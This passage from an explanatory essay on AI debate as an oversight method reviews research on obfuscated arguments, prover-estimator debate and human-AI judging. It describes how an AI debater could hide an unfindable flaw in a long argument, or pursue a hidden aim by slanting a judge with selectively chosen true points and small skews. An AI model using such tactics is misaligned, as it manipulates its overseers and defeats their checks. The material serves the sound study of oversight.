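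Debate also depends on false positions being harder to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar claim on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. Models won more often when they argued for the view they had consistently given beforehand. However, when a separate model compared arguments in pairs, it rated those against the debater's own view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The questions had no agreed answers, so the views that were easier to defend were not necessarily true. The pairwise ratings still give overseers another reason not to take polished writing as a sign of sincerity.

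### A flaw that nobody can find

The debates in these experiments were short, and someone who knew the subject could usually point to what was wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tried out debates between people and in 2020 described a harder case, which they called an *obfuscated argument*. A debater gives a long argument that contains a mistake, but neither side can say where it is.

Suppose an AI claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The AI divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of those 1,000 statements is false. The opponent can discover by a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them for numbers of this size. (Here the opponent could show the judge the test. In most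 subjects there is nothing like it.)

If the judge asks the opponent to name the false statement, the opponent can only guess, and will pick a true one 999 times out of 1,000. The result then depends on the judge's default:

- A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody has found a mistake will accept this false one.
- A judge who rejects an argument whenever the opponent says it contains a mistake somewhere will also reject true arguments of the same length, because a dishonest opponent can always say that.

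Asking for more detail does not help, because each range is still too large to search and the opponent has to guess again at the next level. The sepsis analysis could have the same problem if its conclusion depended on hundreds of small choices about the data. A critic might be fairly sure that the reported benefit was too large to be real without knowing which choice produced it. Even after a debate, the manager would still have to choose between excluding and deferring.

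### Prover–estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the *prover*, makes the claim. The other, the *estimator*, does not have to find the mistake. In outline, the protocol works like this:

1. The prover divides the claim into smaller claims that together would establish it.
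2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

For the 600-digit number, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 statements a probability of 0.999. That implies one expected mistake in total, which is enough to reject the claim that every statement is true. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is clearly wrong, but a prover who does not know where the factor is cannot tell which estimate to choose.

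The difficulty comes when the prover is right. If the number is prime, every statement is true and every estimate should be 1, but the prover can only object that an estimate of 0.999 is slightly too low, and a judge cannot reliably settle such a small difference. The proof therefore assumes that an honest prover has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its steps. An argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence might be stable, but one that fails if any of its 1,000 steps fails is not.

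Under this assumption, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as the opponent. The guarantee also requires that people judge the smallest claims correctly and that training produces AIs that play the game well. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. When a question has none, the protocol in effect excludes the AI's argument, because a prover with a correct but fragile argument may lose. That seems a reasonable default for a safety analysis of a powerful model, but it would reject some good sepsis analyses, because medical statistics often depends on assumptions that cannot be varied much.

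### Influence beyond the verdict

A debate can also end with the right verdict and still influence the judge in ways nobody intended. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed this mathematically. They give a debater two objectives, Φ for success at the task and Ψ for some hidden aim, and suppose that it tries to maximise

Φ + λΨ,

where λ sets how much the hidden aim matters. There are usually many ways to win a debate with true statements. The debater can choose among them, as long as its chance of winning stays acceptable.

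For example, two AIs might debate the new antibiotic and lead the manager to the right decision. But the winner could have picked the true points that make one supplier's monitoring software look essential, and the manager might buy that software next month.

Holland and colleagues studied a protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge rejects a disputed report only if it is wrong by more than a set margin. The debater can therefore skew each report slightly without losing. The researchers proved that the information passed on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each round reveals very little. Their remedy is to have the opposing AI look for repeated small errors in the same direction, which limits the skewing but gives the judge more work.

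The result is theoretical and involves no human judges, so it does not show how often this would happen. For the manager, a wrong verdict is a much more pressing danger. The result matters more to an organisation that settles thousands of questions by debate, because a slight slant could build up without affecting its accuracy figures.

### Combining human and AI judgements

Another approach is to let an AI do part of the judging. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people and AI raters who checked the factual accuracy of AI-written answers. The researchers used the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating when it was not. The combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

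Giving people an AI assistant improved their accuracy further, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. This fits Fok and Weld's theory well, because a person can compare a claim with a source but has no similar way to check a verdict.

Discussion between people and AI was less useful in Carro and colleagues' experiments. After reading a debate, people exchanged short messages with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The models had to defend their assigned sides, so the discussion mostly continued the debate.

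Together, these results favour dividing cases between people and AI over having them confer on every case. As with the reasoning models that Zellinger and Thomson studied, this works only if the AI is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and if people are good at the cases they receive. Many people in Jain and colleagues' study could settle a doubtful claim by looking it up, but the hospital manager would have to find a statistician.

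### Testing the three default rules directly

None of these experiments gave judges instructions for what to do when they could not follow an answer. Judges had to choose one side or the other, so those who could not follow had to guess. A direct comparison would randomly assign non-experts to exclude, defer or escalate in that situation, and let a fourth group decide for themselves.

All participants would see the same AI analyses, some sound and some faulty, and would first say whether they could follow each one. They would accept or refuse the analyses they could follow and apply their group's rule to the rest. The exclude group would keep an existing option that is sometimes wrong, and the escalate group would pay for a real expert, who takes time and makes mistakes.

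Each rule should be tested on a separate group, because people may change what they say they can follow when the consequences change. Someone who knows that "I can't follow this" means losing a promising proposal may claim to understand it, and someone who can send it to an expert may stop trying to understand it. These changes would not show up if one group's answers were used to calculate what every rule would have done. A few questions about the content would show whether people who said they could follow an analysis really did.

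Researchers should compare the groups by accuracy and by the combined harm from their mistakes and effort spent on checks. They should also vary how often the AI is right, since a test with a 50% error rate favours exclusion and one with a 1% error rate favours deference almost regardless of how people behave. The groups would have to be much larger than 92 people making one decision each, because distinguishing 80% accuracy from 85% takes about 900 independent decisions per group.

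The hospital could run a small version of these experiments by asking managers from other hospitals to read its forty old proposals, without seeing the outcomes, and mark the ones they could not follow. Only two of the forty failed, so the hospital would have to add analyses with planted errors.
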